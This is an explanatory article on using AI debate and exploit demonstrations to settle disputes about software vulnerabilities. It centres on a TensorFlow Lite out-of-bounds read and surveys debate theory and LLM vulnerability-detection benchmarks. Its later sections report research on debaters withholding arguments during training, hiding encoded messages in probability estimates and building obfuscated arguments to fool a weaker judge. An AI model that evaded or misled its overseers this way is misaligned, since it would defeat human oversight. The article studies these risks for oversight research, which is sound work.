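# Settling disputes between AI models about software security by demonstrating exploits

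## What two models dispute when they disagree about code

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its security rules forbid, such as reading another person's data or taking over the machine. AI models, like programmers, can disagree about whether a piece of code contains one. One model may report a vulnerability in a function that another model considers safe. The judge who decides between them may be a person, a third model or a program, and is often worse at reading the code than either side. The judge can weigh the two arguments or ask for an exploit to run.

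Some of these disagreements arise because "vulnerability" has several definitions. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, from the Carnegie Mellon University group that helps researchers and vendors disclose flaws, defines the term broadly as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". An example of an implicit policy is that a function for picking items out of a list must not return the contents of neighbouring memory, which almost everyone expects but hardly anyone writes down. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, collects more than a dozen definitions that differ in substance. One includes any mistake in software that causes unintended behaviour, while another requires that somebody be able to use the weakness to violate the system's security policy. Two models could therefore agree on every fact about a function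 and still disagree about whether it has a vulnerability.

Exploiting a vulnerability means making use of it. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or program that exploits a vulnerability to show that it is real. CERT/CC contrasts reports that include a PoC with reports that only warn of a general problem in some product. In an exploit demonstration, someone runs the PoC while a checker observes whether the alleged effect occurs.

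### Two debaters and a weaker judge

The idea of having AI models argue before a less capable judge comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). People can train a model by rewarding the answers they approve of, but this stops working once the answers are too complicated for them to assess. The paper therefore proposes a game in which two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human decides which model gave the most useful, true information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

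Irving and colleagues give the example of a traveller asking where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of these points, but can judge each one once someone raises it. Similarly, an amateur Go player who can't evaluate a professional's opening move can still watch two professionals finish the game and count the score.

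All of this depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues offer some support from complexity theory, but they treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

Their own test was small. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the opposing players chose the six. In those games, the liar had to name the false digit before play began. When the liar could leave the digit open and adapt the lie during play, the honest player won only 74.4% of games. The players were search algorithms with full access to the judge and exchanged no words, so these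 figures are weak evidence about language models arguing in prose.

Players in the game could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, which does matter for code. Irving and colleagues say that debate needs this restriction whenever the judge can't see everything. Two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. They also built a version in which two people argued in ordinary language over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. This limit was less restrictive than it sounds, because if Alice makes a false statement about the colour of some spot, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can take the statement as true. Irving and colleagues played this version only informally, but found it extremely difficult to lie.

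### Claims that a judge can run

Most of the questions that people would like debate to answer can't be settled by a direct check, such as revealing a pixel of an image. Whether an employer should interview a certain candidate, another of Irving and colleagues' examples, remains a matter of the judge's opinion however long the debaters talk. Code is unusual because some claims about it are claims about what a machine will do, such as "This function reads outside its data when it receives the number −1." A judge who can't understand any of the source code can run the function with −1 and see whether it does, without trusting either debater, as long as neither debater controls the machine.

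A program that reads the wrong memory often keeps running, with only a slightly wrong number somewhere in its output, so watching for such errors takes a tool called a sanitizer. It adds checks to the program when the programmer builds it, and these report an error the moment it occurs. The best-known sanitizer for memory errors is AddressSanitizer, which typically slows programs to about half speed. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the manual from the project that maintains the tool, explains that the program prints a report and stops at the first error, because anything it did after a memory corruption could mislead. The manual also advises users who suspect a false positive, meaning a report of an error that isn't there, to look again, since the error is most likely real. That is the developers' own assessment, but it does explain why a judge gives a sanitizer report more weight than a model's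 opinion.

Somebody also has to find an input that triggers the error. A person or a model can work one out by reading the code. The other common method is fuzzing, or running a program on a very large number of generated inputs and keeping any that make it fail. People can do this without knowing where the flaw might be. They usually combine fuzzing with a sanitizer, so that errors that would otherwise go unnoticed also count as failures.

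### A missing check in TensorFlow Lite

A real flaw in TensorFlow Lite illustrates the possible disagreements. TensorFlow is an open-source machine-learning library that began at Google, and TensorFlow Lite is its version for phones and other small devices. Two of its operations, Gather and GatherNd, pick items out of an array by position. The array is stored in memory as a row of slots, and an index counts slots from the start of the row. Unless the code checks for negative indices, an index of −3 leads to memory before the array, where the program may be storing something else.

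Some versions of the code didn't check for negative indices. According to *CVE-2021-37687 Detail*, an entry published on 12 August 2021 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could "read arbitrary data from the heap" by crafting a model with negative indices. The heap is the region of memory from which a program takes space as it runs. The "model" here is a file that TensorFlow executes, not one of the two models in the dispute, and is called a "model file" from here on. The developers fixed the flaw for version 2.6.0 and also patched three older release lines, so it is long out of date as a threat.

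CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known flaws, classes this one as an out-of-bounds read with a medium severity of 5.5 out of 10 (MITRE, *Heap OOB in TensorFlow Lite's `Gather*` implementations*, 2021). The attack isn't complicated, but it requires some local access to the machine. It could expose private data, though it doesn't let the attacker change anything or shut the program down. GitHub's advisory, *Heap OOB in TFLite's `Gather*` implementations* (2021), includes a short script that a judge could run. *Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) uses the flaw to illustrate a mock court in which one language model accuses the code and another defends it.

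Suppose, then, that two models are looking at the unpatched function. One of them says that it is vulnerable and the other that it should stay as it is. Between them they might make any of these four claims:

1. A negative index makes the function read memory that it has no right to read.
2. No caller can pass it a negative index.
3. A negative index would almost never occur.
4. A check on every index would cost too much speed.

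They sound like moves in a single argument, but a judge would need quite different things to settle them.

A dispute over whether a negative index makes a function read forbidden memory is easy to settle. It can be tested by building the function with a sanitizer, passing it a negative index, and checking whether the sanitizer reports an error.

The claim that no caller can pass a negative number is about reachability, which is whether an attacker can get the program to execute the flawed code with harmful input. A "caller" is any other code that uses the function. If every caller rejects negative numbers first, the flaw is still in the source but nobody can exploit it. Vendors often rely on this reasoning. CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency, lists five standard reasons a vendor may give for declaring a product unaffected by a known flaw. Two of them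 are that the product never executes the vulnerable code and that an adversary can't control it. CISA describes these justifications as assertions, so a reader may have no evidence to check. The equivalent wording in SPDX's *VexJustificationType*, part of a standard format for describing software components, is that an attacker "cannot mount any anticipated attack", which doesn't cover attacks that nobody anticipated.

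In the TensorFlow case, the indices can come from the model file, so the answer depends on who can supply that file. An outsider can do so if the app opens files from strangers, but not if it only loads the file its developers shipped. A judge can't tell from the source of Gather which kind of app will use it. That information belongs in the threat model, which states the assumptions about what an attacker can do and what needs protecting. If the two debaters assume different threat models, they can both be right.

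TensorFlow's published security policy, as it stood in June 2026, treats a model file as a program, so opening an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code. Memory errors in TensorFlow's operations count as security issues only when an attacker can reach and exploit them through "production-grade, benign models". The policy doesn't mention CVE-2021-37687, the subject of a 2021 advisory from the developers about crafted files full of negative indices. On a plain reading, though, such a file would no longer qualify. The sanitizer would print the same report whether or not the error counted as a security issue. This is presumably why the policy calls for reports to include both a minimal example of the flaw and an explanation of who could exploit it and what they would gain.

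If an attack requires a negative index, the attacker will send one every time, however rarely one turns up in ordinary use. "It would almost never occur" may well be true of accidents, though an honest engineer could easily write an index of −1, which conventionally means the last item in a list in Python, the language in which most people build these files. Running the code doesn't refute the claim, because a single bad input is compatible with "almost never".

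A model can object that a check would slow the program down while conceding everything else. A judge can measure part of this by timing the function with and without the check. Whether the slowdown is too much depends on what the device is for and how bad a leak would be, and no measurement can settle that. Programmers do leave checks out for this reason. AddressSanitizer, which checks memory accesses throughout a program, roughly doubles its running time, and LLVM's developers intend it for testing and advise against building it into released software. Comparing each index with zero should take far less time. TensorFlow's developers patched both operations, so they evidently found a fix that was fast enough for them.

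### One bad input against any number of good ones

If the defending model says "this code is safe", the accusing model can refute it with one negative index that reads outside the array. The accusing model can accept that the function behaved correctly on a million other inputs and still be right.

The defending model has no equivalent way to prove its case. Suppose it runs the unpatched function on every index from 0 to the end of the array, for thousands of arrays. Every test passes despite the flaw, because none of them uses a negative index. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in his lecture *The Humble Programmer* (1972) that testing can be very effective at showing that a program has bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He wanted programmers to prove their programs correct instead, developing the proof and the program together.

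Testing can show that code has no bugs when the possible inputs are few enough to try them all, an exception Dijkstra acknowledged, according to the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. A computer could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a single 32-bit index. But two such indices have about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion a second. Gather accepts whole lists of indices, and arrays of many sizes, so it has far too many possible inputs to try them all.

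Disputes about security are even harder to settle, because a claim that something is secure is partly a prediction about what attackers will manage to do. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation could justify calling an arbitrary system secure, because a system with no known vulnerabilities may still have undiscovered ones. Proofs don't fully avoid this problem, since they depend on assumptions about what an attacker can do.

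Herley also points out that if no observation can show that a thing is secure, then no observation can show that a charge of insecurity is wrong. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute someone who says that an attacker will guess it eventually. Similarly, no number of passing tests can refute a model's claim that "there is a vulnerability somewhere in this code". But a single run can confirm or refute a claim that names an input, such as "an index of −1 makes this function read outside its array".

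## Which security claims a judge can check

A judge can settle a claim about an index of −1 in one run because the input to try is part of the claim. For many security claims, a model asserts only that some input x makes program P break rule R. The model can prove this by producing x, so that the judge can run P on it. Such an input is a witness, meaning evidence that lets a judge confirm a claim with little work.

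Most of the claims in the TensorFlow Lite dispute have no witness that would confirm them:

| Claim about the unpatched function | General form | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A negative index makes it read forbidden memory | Some input breaks the rule | One run that breaks the rule | A proof that no index does |
| No caller can pass it a negative index | No input breaks the rule | A proof that covers every caller | One run in which a caller passes a negative index |
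| A negative index would almost never occur | Such inputs are rare | An estimate from a sample of inputs | A higher estimate |
| A check would cost too much speed | The fix is not worth its cost | A value judgement, helped by measurements | A different value judgement |

A single run can confirm the claim about forbidden memory or refute the claim about callers. The claim about callers also has to name a program. TensorFlow Lite is a library, so its callers include apps that nobody has written yet, and a proof can't cover those without assuming something about them.

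"Almost never" is a claim about a proportion, which a judge can estimate by sampling. The two models first have to agree on what to sample, since the indices developers write and the indices attackers write are different populations.

Research on debate mostly avoids value judgements, such as whether a check is worth having. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained through debate is safe. It restricts the argument to conceptual and empirical questions.

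### How often the judge may be wrong

Complexity theorists use two numbers to describe a verifier's mistakes in an interactive proof, where a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with the weaker verifier. Here the prover is a debating model and the verifier is the judge. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) use neural networks for both roles, include code checking among their test tasks, and define the two numbers as follows.

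- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the judge to accept it with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the judge rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover says.

The errors ε_c and ε_s must add up to less than 1, which means the judge must do better than random guessing. A judge who ignored the evidence and accepted 70% of claims at random would reject 30% of true claims (ε_c = 0.3) and accept 70% of false ones (ε_s = 0.7), for a total of exactly 1. If the judge does better than this, repeating the process and combining the verdicts can shrink both errors, as long as the mistakes are independent. They aren't independent when a sanitizer misreads one kind of memory access, because it will make the same mistake on every run.

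When a judge runs a witness under a sanitizer, ε_s covers false positives, and ε_c covers real flaws whose witness doesn't trigger a report, perhaps because the fault depends on timing. Soundness has to hold against every possible prover, but completeness only requires that one good prover exists. A judge can therefore have an excellent test for witnesses and never use it, because the model arguing the case didn't find an input that triggers the flaw.

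### One message or many

How much a judge can settle depends on how long the exchange lasts. Theorists usually limit the judge to polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a witness that a judge can check within that limit. Hammond and Adam-Day compare seven protocols. The one in which a single prover sends a single message covers NP, since that message has to contain the whole witness.

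A judge can check the claim that some input of at most 1,000 bytes makes a function read outside its array by running the function on such an input, as long as the function finishes quickly. The claim that no such input exists is harder to check. One example can disprove it, but most theorists expect that, in general, there is no short proof when it is true.

An opponent can help a judge check a claim about every input without running them all. Suppose Alice says that a function is safe, and Bob may reply with one input to show that it isn't. If Bob is certain to find a bad input whenever one exists, his silence shows that Alice is right. The judge only has to run the input Bob gives, if he gives one.

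With more turns, debaters can handle more complicated claims. "Some patch stops every attack" takes two turns, in which Alice names the patch and Bob names an attack. Irving and colleagues describe longer debates as a chain in which there is a statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, until the judge can check what is left. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, and both sides play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

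The extra power is easiest to see in a dispute about a long computation. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about what a program's memory contains after 1,048,576 steps. Alice says what it contained halfway through, and Bob says which half of the run she has wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after 20 splits only one step is left, which the judge can carry out. Doubling the length of the run adds only one split, so the run could be exponentially long. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and they don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

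Hammond and Adam-Day's comparison also gives PSPACE for a single prover who answers a long series of questions from the judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that researchers added an opponent because the classic single-prover methods need the whole computation in mathematical form, and fail if some steps consult a "black box", such as a person's judgement or the web. A security dispute usually includes some steps that have a mathematical form, such as a processor's instructions, and some that don't, such as deciding whether an attacker could supply a particular file.

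### Debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice must be able to state what the memory contained halfway through a run, even if the run is too long for any real computer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) remove this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited time, and the judge needs far less time than the honest debater.

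In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her computation, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can check every step, so he can find any error. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is.

The judge doesn't have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum for debaters of unlimited ability. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob picks one to dispute. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob picked, one bit for Alice's value of that gate, and two for its inputs, for a total of 23 bits out of more than a million.

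People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2023 paper also covers judgements that vary at random. Alice states how likely a person is to say yes at each step, and if Bob objects, the judge polls people about that step. This works only if shifting every judgement's probability by up to δ shifts the final answer's probability by at most Kδ, for some modest K. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

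The size of the poll depends on K, not on the length of the argument. With the constants printed in the protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked version of the proof, which uses different constants. In either version, Alice has to write out an argument that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time.

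### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debaters could avoid writing out most of a complete argument by expanding only the parts they disagree about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function through on that input. The reviewer then disputes only the step that calls a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change. If the author had to write out the complete argument, it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

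This reviewer knew where to look, but in some debates nobody does. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on debates between people, gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits the claim into two parts, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these is false but can't say which without factoring the number.

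Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, meaning a long argument in which only a few steps are false and neither debater knows which. They doubt that the RSA argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain what is odd about it. But their human debaters built less conspicuous obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they had been studying. They kept adding plausible subclaims, each about 50% likely to be true if the debater's answer was wrong, so that with enough of them some were almost certainly false. The judge can't reject every long argument, because true ones can be just as long.

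A safety argument for code can easily be long and have only one false step. Suppose a model argues in 1,000 steps that a program is safe, and exactly one step is false. A judge who checks 10 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, the judge sees ten correct steps, just as if the argument were sound. The judge would have to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding the error, and 950 for a 95% chance.

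Spot checks work much better when an argument's conclusion can still hold despite a few errors. If the conclusion fails only when at least a quarter of the steps are false, ten random checks of a failed argument will find a false step about 94% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search or that still hold with a few flaws.

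### Estimating instead of pointing

In the prover-estimator protocol of 2025, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Bob no longer has to say where the flaw is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns points according to how far off Bob was, but only if she got the direction right.

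Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by at most one point, so Alice gains little from a flaw she can't find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues attach several conditions to this result. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so Alice can make only a few at a time. To win with a true claim, she must be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An unstable argument loses even when it is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. The protection against false claims holds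 on average over some distribution of questions, not for each question. In July 2026 the team corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) drops the probabilities and has Bob calculate how sensitive Alice's argument is. In the paper's example, a claim holds if most published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support, so Bob can pick one of those at random and catch her with probability at least 1/4. Li and colleagues would give this argument a sensitivity of 4. If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, a single error would overturn her argument. Bob could then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice would lose.

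When the debaters split subclaims again over several rounds, Bob's chances of catching a false claim in each round multiply together. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so about 300 repetitions give him a 99% chance of catching it. By comparison, splitting each claim into 99 subclaims in all three rounds would leave nearly a million final subclaims to check individually. Unlike the 2025 result, this one holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does.

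Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. An argument whose 1,000 steps must all be true has a sensitivity of 1,000, so a checker needs at least 900 judgements to be right 95% of the time.

This is discouraging for claims that code is safe. A program stays within its memory only if every access does, so the obvious safety argument is a long list of claims that must all be true. Overlapping protections help, because an argument that relies on a check in the caller and another in the function can still hold if it is wrong about one of them. The lower bound also assumes that the only way to learn whether a step is true is to ask the judge. With code, Bob can read the source or run a fuzzer, and may find the bad access directly.

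### Where real code and real models differ

The value of Bob's silence as evidence depends on how good he is at finding bugs. If he misses one exploitable input in a program that accepts billions, the judge may wrongly conclude that the code is safe. Chen and colleagues raise a related objection to debate, which is that it assumes the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They show that a single prover can replace the two debaters when the result would still hold if a small fraction of judgements were wrong, because the judge can then rely on spot checks. A list in which every item has to be true doesn't meet that condition.

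A model might also withhold an objection it could have made. Buhl and colleagues worry that models could avoid certain strong arguments during training so that training never reinforces those arguments. Their safety argument needs a guarantee against this, and they wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to obtain one.

Guarantees that hold on average are weak in security because an attacker picks the case. A debater might be honest about nearly all ordinary code and still fail on a program written to get past a reviewer.

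Programs are also less orderly than the computations in the theorems. Irving and colleagues note that repeatedly splitting a run in half works only if the run is deterministic, meaning that the same start always leads to the same end. Many real programs run several threads at once or respond to a network, so two honest debaters could run the same input and report different memory contents. Someone must also state rule R before a judge can find the step that breaks it, and this can be difficult. Hammond and Adam-Day's running example is a programming task whose specification consists partly of ordinary language and unstated knowledge about the world, and is too hard to formalize.

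Most of these theorems assume that the debaters already know how to win. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask whether debaters could learn this from the judge's verdicts alone. In some cases opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating ones can after a fixed number of mistakes. On some problems, the best learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. This is a reason to prefer verdicts from running a witness, wherever the claim allows it, over a judge's impression of an argument.

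Debaters can influence what else a judge believes even when their statements are accurate and the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge comes away with a view about maintenance, although nobody asked about it. Similarly, a model that knows of five real flaws in a program can win by demonstrating any one of them, and its choice may influence which component the judge distrusts.

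Holland and colleagues measure this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states probabilities. She can shift each probability slightly to encode a hidden message, by too little for Bob to challenge, and her chance of winning barely changes. Over many rounds the shifts add up to a clear signal. If Bob can also challenge the average over a run of recent rounds, he catches the larger shifts. A debater who makes them then wins less than 1% of the time, while one who doesn't wins at least 60% of the time. This requires more work from the judge, and sufficiently small shifts still go undetected.

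## Letting the models argue without running the code

Researchers who have had language models argue about vulnerabilities have mostly used much simpler protocols than the ones in these proofs. They write a prompt for each role instead of training the models to win debates. The models take turns writing about a function, and then a model reads the text and gives a verdict without anyone running the code.

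### A mock trial

VulTrial, the mock court that Widyasari and colleagues built, has four roles:

1. The security researcher acts as prosecutor. It reads the function and lists possible vulnerabilities, with a reason and a likely impact for each.
2. The code author acts as defence lawyer. It must either refute each alleged vulnerability or accept it and propose a fix.
3. The moderator writes a neutral summary of both sides.
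4. The review board acts as jury. It reads the function and everything the others wrote, then rules each alleged vulnerability valid, partially valid or invalid, rates its severity and recommends an action.

VulTrial labels a function vulnerable only if the board finds at least one valid, high-severity flaw that needs immediate repair. Widyasari and colleagues chose this strict rule to reduce false positives, and users can loosen it.

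In the TensorFlow Lite example, the researcher alleged an out-of-bounds read and a problem with how the function handles data types. The author accepted the first claim and proposed a fix, but replied, correctly, that the function already handles unsupported types safely. The board ruled the out-of-bounds read valid and of high severity, so VulTrial flagged the function. The board called the type-handling claim partially valid because later changes to the code might introduce a problem.

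The verdict was right, but it depended on the severity rating. If the board had rated the flaw medium, as the CVE catalogue does, VulTrial would have passed the function as safe, even though both sides agreed that it could read outside its array. The two sides disagreed only about a different claim, which was false, and the board gave it partial credit.

In GPTLens, an earlier system from *Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2023), an auditor proposes vulnerabilities and a critic scores each one for correctness, severity and profitability to an attacker. There is no separate jury, so the critic's scores decide the verdict. GPTLens was designed for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money. In one published example, the auditor alleged three flaws in a contract, but only one was real. The critic gave that one a high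 score and the other two low scores. For one of those two, the auditor had overlooked a condition in the code.

Widyasari and colleagues adapted GPTLens to ordinary code by replacing "smart contract" with "code" in its prompts. The critic was lenient. With GPT-4o, the median final score was 6.75 on a scale from 0 to 9, where anything below 5 counts as safe. The auditor also ran twice on each function and usually listed six possible flaws, so the critic had many chances to accept a false one.

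### Pairs of nearly identical functions

Both systems were tested on PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions that Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. Part of the dataset pairs vulnerable functions with the versions their developers fixed. The two versions in a pair share at least 80% of their text, and the fix may be only an added check or a different buffer size. Recognising the sort of code that tends to have flaws therefore doesn't help a model tell them apart. StarCoder2, a code model that Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul, got both versions right in only 2.3% of pairs and labelled both safe in 88.3%.

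A model can get both versions right, call both vulnerable, call both safe, or get them backwards. Someone who flipped a coin for each function would get each of these results 25% of the time. Widyasari and colleagues used 435 pairs, with these results for GPT-4o:

| System | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Backwards | Accuracy per function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
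| One model, reasoning step by step | 9.2% | 9.9% | 74.3% | 6.7% | 51.3% |
| GPTLens | 10.1% | 55.4% | 28.0% | 6.4% | 51.8% |
| VulTrial | 18.6% | 41.1% | 28.7% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| VulTrial with a trained moderator | 22.1% | 35.4% | 30.8% | 11.7% | 55.2% |
| Coin flips | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

VulTrial got 81 of the 435 pairs right, compared with 40 for the single model and 44 for GPTLens. Widyasari and colleagues emphasise the relative gains, which were 102% over the single model and 84% over GPTLens.

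Random guessing would get more pairs right than any of these systems, because they usually give both versions the same verdict. A fairer test compares the pairs a system gets right with the pairs it gets backwards, since guessing produces about as many of each. VulTrial got 81 right and 50 backwards, so it can tell the versions apart slightly better than chance. Because half the functions are vulnerable, the accuracy in the table's last column is 50% plus half the difference between the "both right" and "backwards" rates.

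Relative gains can also be misleading. With the older GPT-3.5, VulTrial got 152% more pairs right than a single model, but it got 68 pairs right and 62 backwards, for an accuracy of 50.7%. The single model had called nearly everything safe, so it got few pairs either right or backwards. VulTrial flagged more functions, which raised both numbers.

The pair test has weaknesses as a measure of who won an argument. It scores only the verdict, so a model gets credit for flagging a vulnerable function even if it describes a flaw that isn't there. Ding and colleagues also label the fixed version as benign, although it may contain another, unreported flaw. The models see only one function, which often isn't enough to tell whether an attacker could reach the flaw. *AEGIS* (2026) still uses the same 435 pairs to compare a newer system with VulTrial and GPTLens.

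### Longer arguments and better summaries

With the trained moderator, VulTrial became less accurate as Widyasari and colleagues added rounds of debate. The share of pairs it got right fell from 22.1% after one round to 20.0% after two and 18.6% after three. The share in which it called both versions vulnerable rose from 35.4% to 44.6%.

The two sides had become more agreeable. In the first round the author accepted 1.7 alleged flaws for every one it refuted, and by the third round the ratio was three to one. In 31% of cases, the researcher dropped an allegation after the author disputed it. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, conceding a false allegation means losing. VulTrial doesn't penalise the author for this, so these results are weak evidence of how debaters trained to win would behave.

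The defence still helped. Without the author, VulTrial got 14.5% of pairs right instead of 22.1%, and it called both versions vulnerable in 63.7% of pairs. When the author gave the verdict, with no moderator or board, it called both versions vulnerable in 93.6% of pairs.

Training the moderator helped more than training any other role. Widyasari and colleagues trained it on examples from only 50 pairs, and its summaries became about 16% shorter. Training the author role on the same number of pairs reduced the score from 18.6% to 12.0%. The author had learned to refute four allegations for every one it accepted, so real flaws also went unflagged. Widyasari and colleagues also report that removing the moderator lowers the score to 7.4%, but all four figures for that version are identical to those for a version with three trained roles, so one set is probably a copying error.

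### Tests by the developers of rival systems

*VulAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares VulTrial with a system of its own. Its figures for VulTrial on PrimeVul, including an accuracy of 53.4%, match those Widyasari and colleagues had published, so they aren't independent confirmation. The new evidence comes from SVEN, a smaller dataset of vulnerable and fixed code that its creators checked by hand. VulTrial, again using GPT-4o, was right about 52.0% of these functions and called 95.2% of the fixed ones vulnerable. The percentages correspond to a test set of 83 pairs, of which VulTrial got four right.

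Another common measure, the F1 score, combines the share of real flaws a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct. VulTrial's F1 score on SVEN was 67.2%, only slightly above the 66.7% that a program would get by calling every function vulnerable.

VulAgent did better, getting 26.6% of PrimeVul pairs right and reaching an accuracy of 58.4%. Its agents turn each alleged flaw into a list of conditions that would have to hold, then search the surrounding program for evidence against those conditions, rather than arguing for and against the code. Suppose an agent alleges that an overlong input would overflow a buffer. If the function's caller rejects anything over 256 characters, VulAgent drops the allegation because the overlong input can't reach the buffer. On SVEN, supplying the surrounding code raised the share of pairs VulAgent got right from 20.5% to 26.5%.

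ReasonVul, presented in *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has the best result among these systems. One agent compares the code with a published set of secure-coding rules, another compares it with a similar past flaw, and a third considers how an attacker might break it. None is assigned the role of prosecutor or defence lawyer. If the agents disagree, each reads the others' reasoning and either revises its verdict or argues back. If they still disagree after two rounds, ReasonVul labels the function safe.

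ReasonVul got 40.0% of the PrimeVul pairs right, with an accuracy of 69.8%. Those figures imply that it reversed the labels in only two of the 435 pairs. In one case, two agents had judged a Linux kernel function safe but changed their verdicts after the agent taking an attacker's perspective argued that a number in it could overflow. The discussion could also suppress correct findings. The final verdicts missed 25 vulnerabilities that only the rule-following agent had found and 12 that only the agent making comparisons with past flaws had found.

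Debate explains only part of the lead over VulTrial. The three agents use different models (Phi-4, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3), and two of them can look things up. The attacker-minded agent alone got 27.8% of pairs right, compared with 22.1% for VulTrial. Peng and colleagues say they re-ran every rival system, but their VulTrial figures are the same as the published ones for GPT-4o with a trained moderator.

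Peng and colleagues make a stronger claim for debate itself. The agents initially disagreed about 542 functions. Debate led to the right verdict on 389 of them, while a majority vote would have been right on only 49. The figure of 49 is hard to believe, because if these functions come from the main test, the accuracies reported for each agent alone imply that the majority was right about roughly 330. Debate would still beat voting, but by a much smaller margin. Their separate test of debate length also suggests a moderate benefit. The agents judged 21.7% of pairs correctly by majority vote, 26.5% after one round of debate and 30.4% after two. Further rounds lowered the score, as they had for VulTrial.

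### One true remark

The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, tested newer ones on 1,000 short PrimeVul functions, half of them vulnerable. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra, were right about 70% of the time without any debate. This isn't directly comparable with VulTrial's 54%, because Hu and colleagues drew vulnerable and benign functions separately instead of using matched pairs. The result still suggests that using a better model can improve accuracy more than adding a courtroom-style debate.

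Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to know how easily somebody could talk a model out of a correct verdict without lying. Whenever one of 18 models judged a function correctly, the researchers asked it again about the same function, adding one sentence presented as an analyst's note. Luna wrote the notes with access to the right answer. Each note had to be true and couldn't state a verdict, but was meant to push the model toward the wrong answer.

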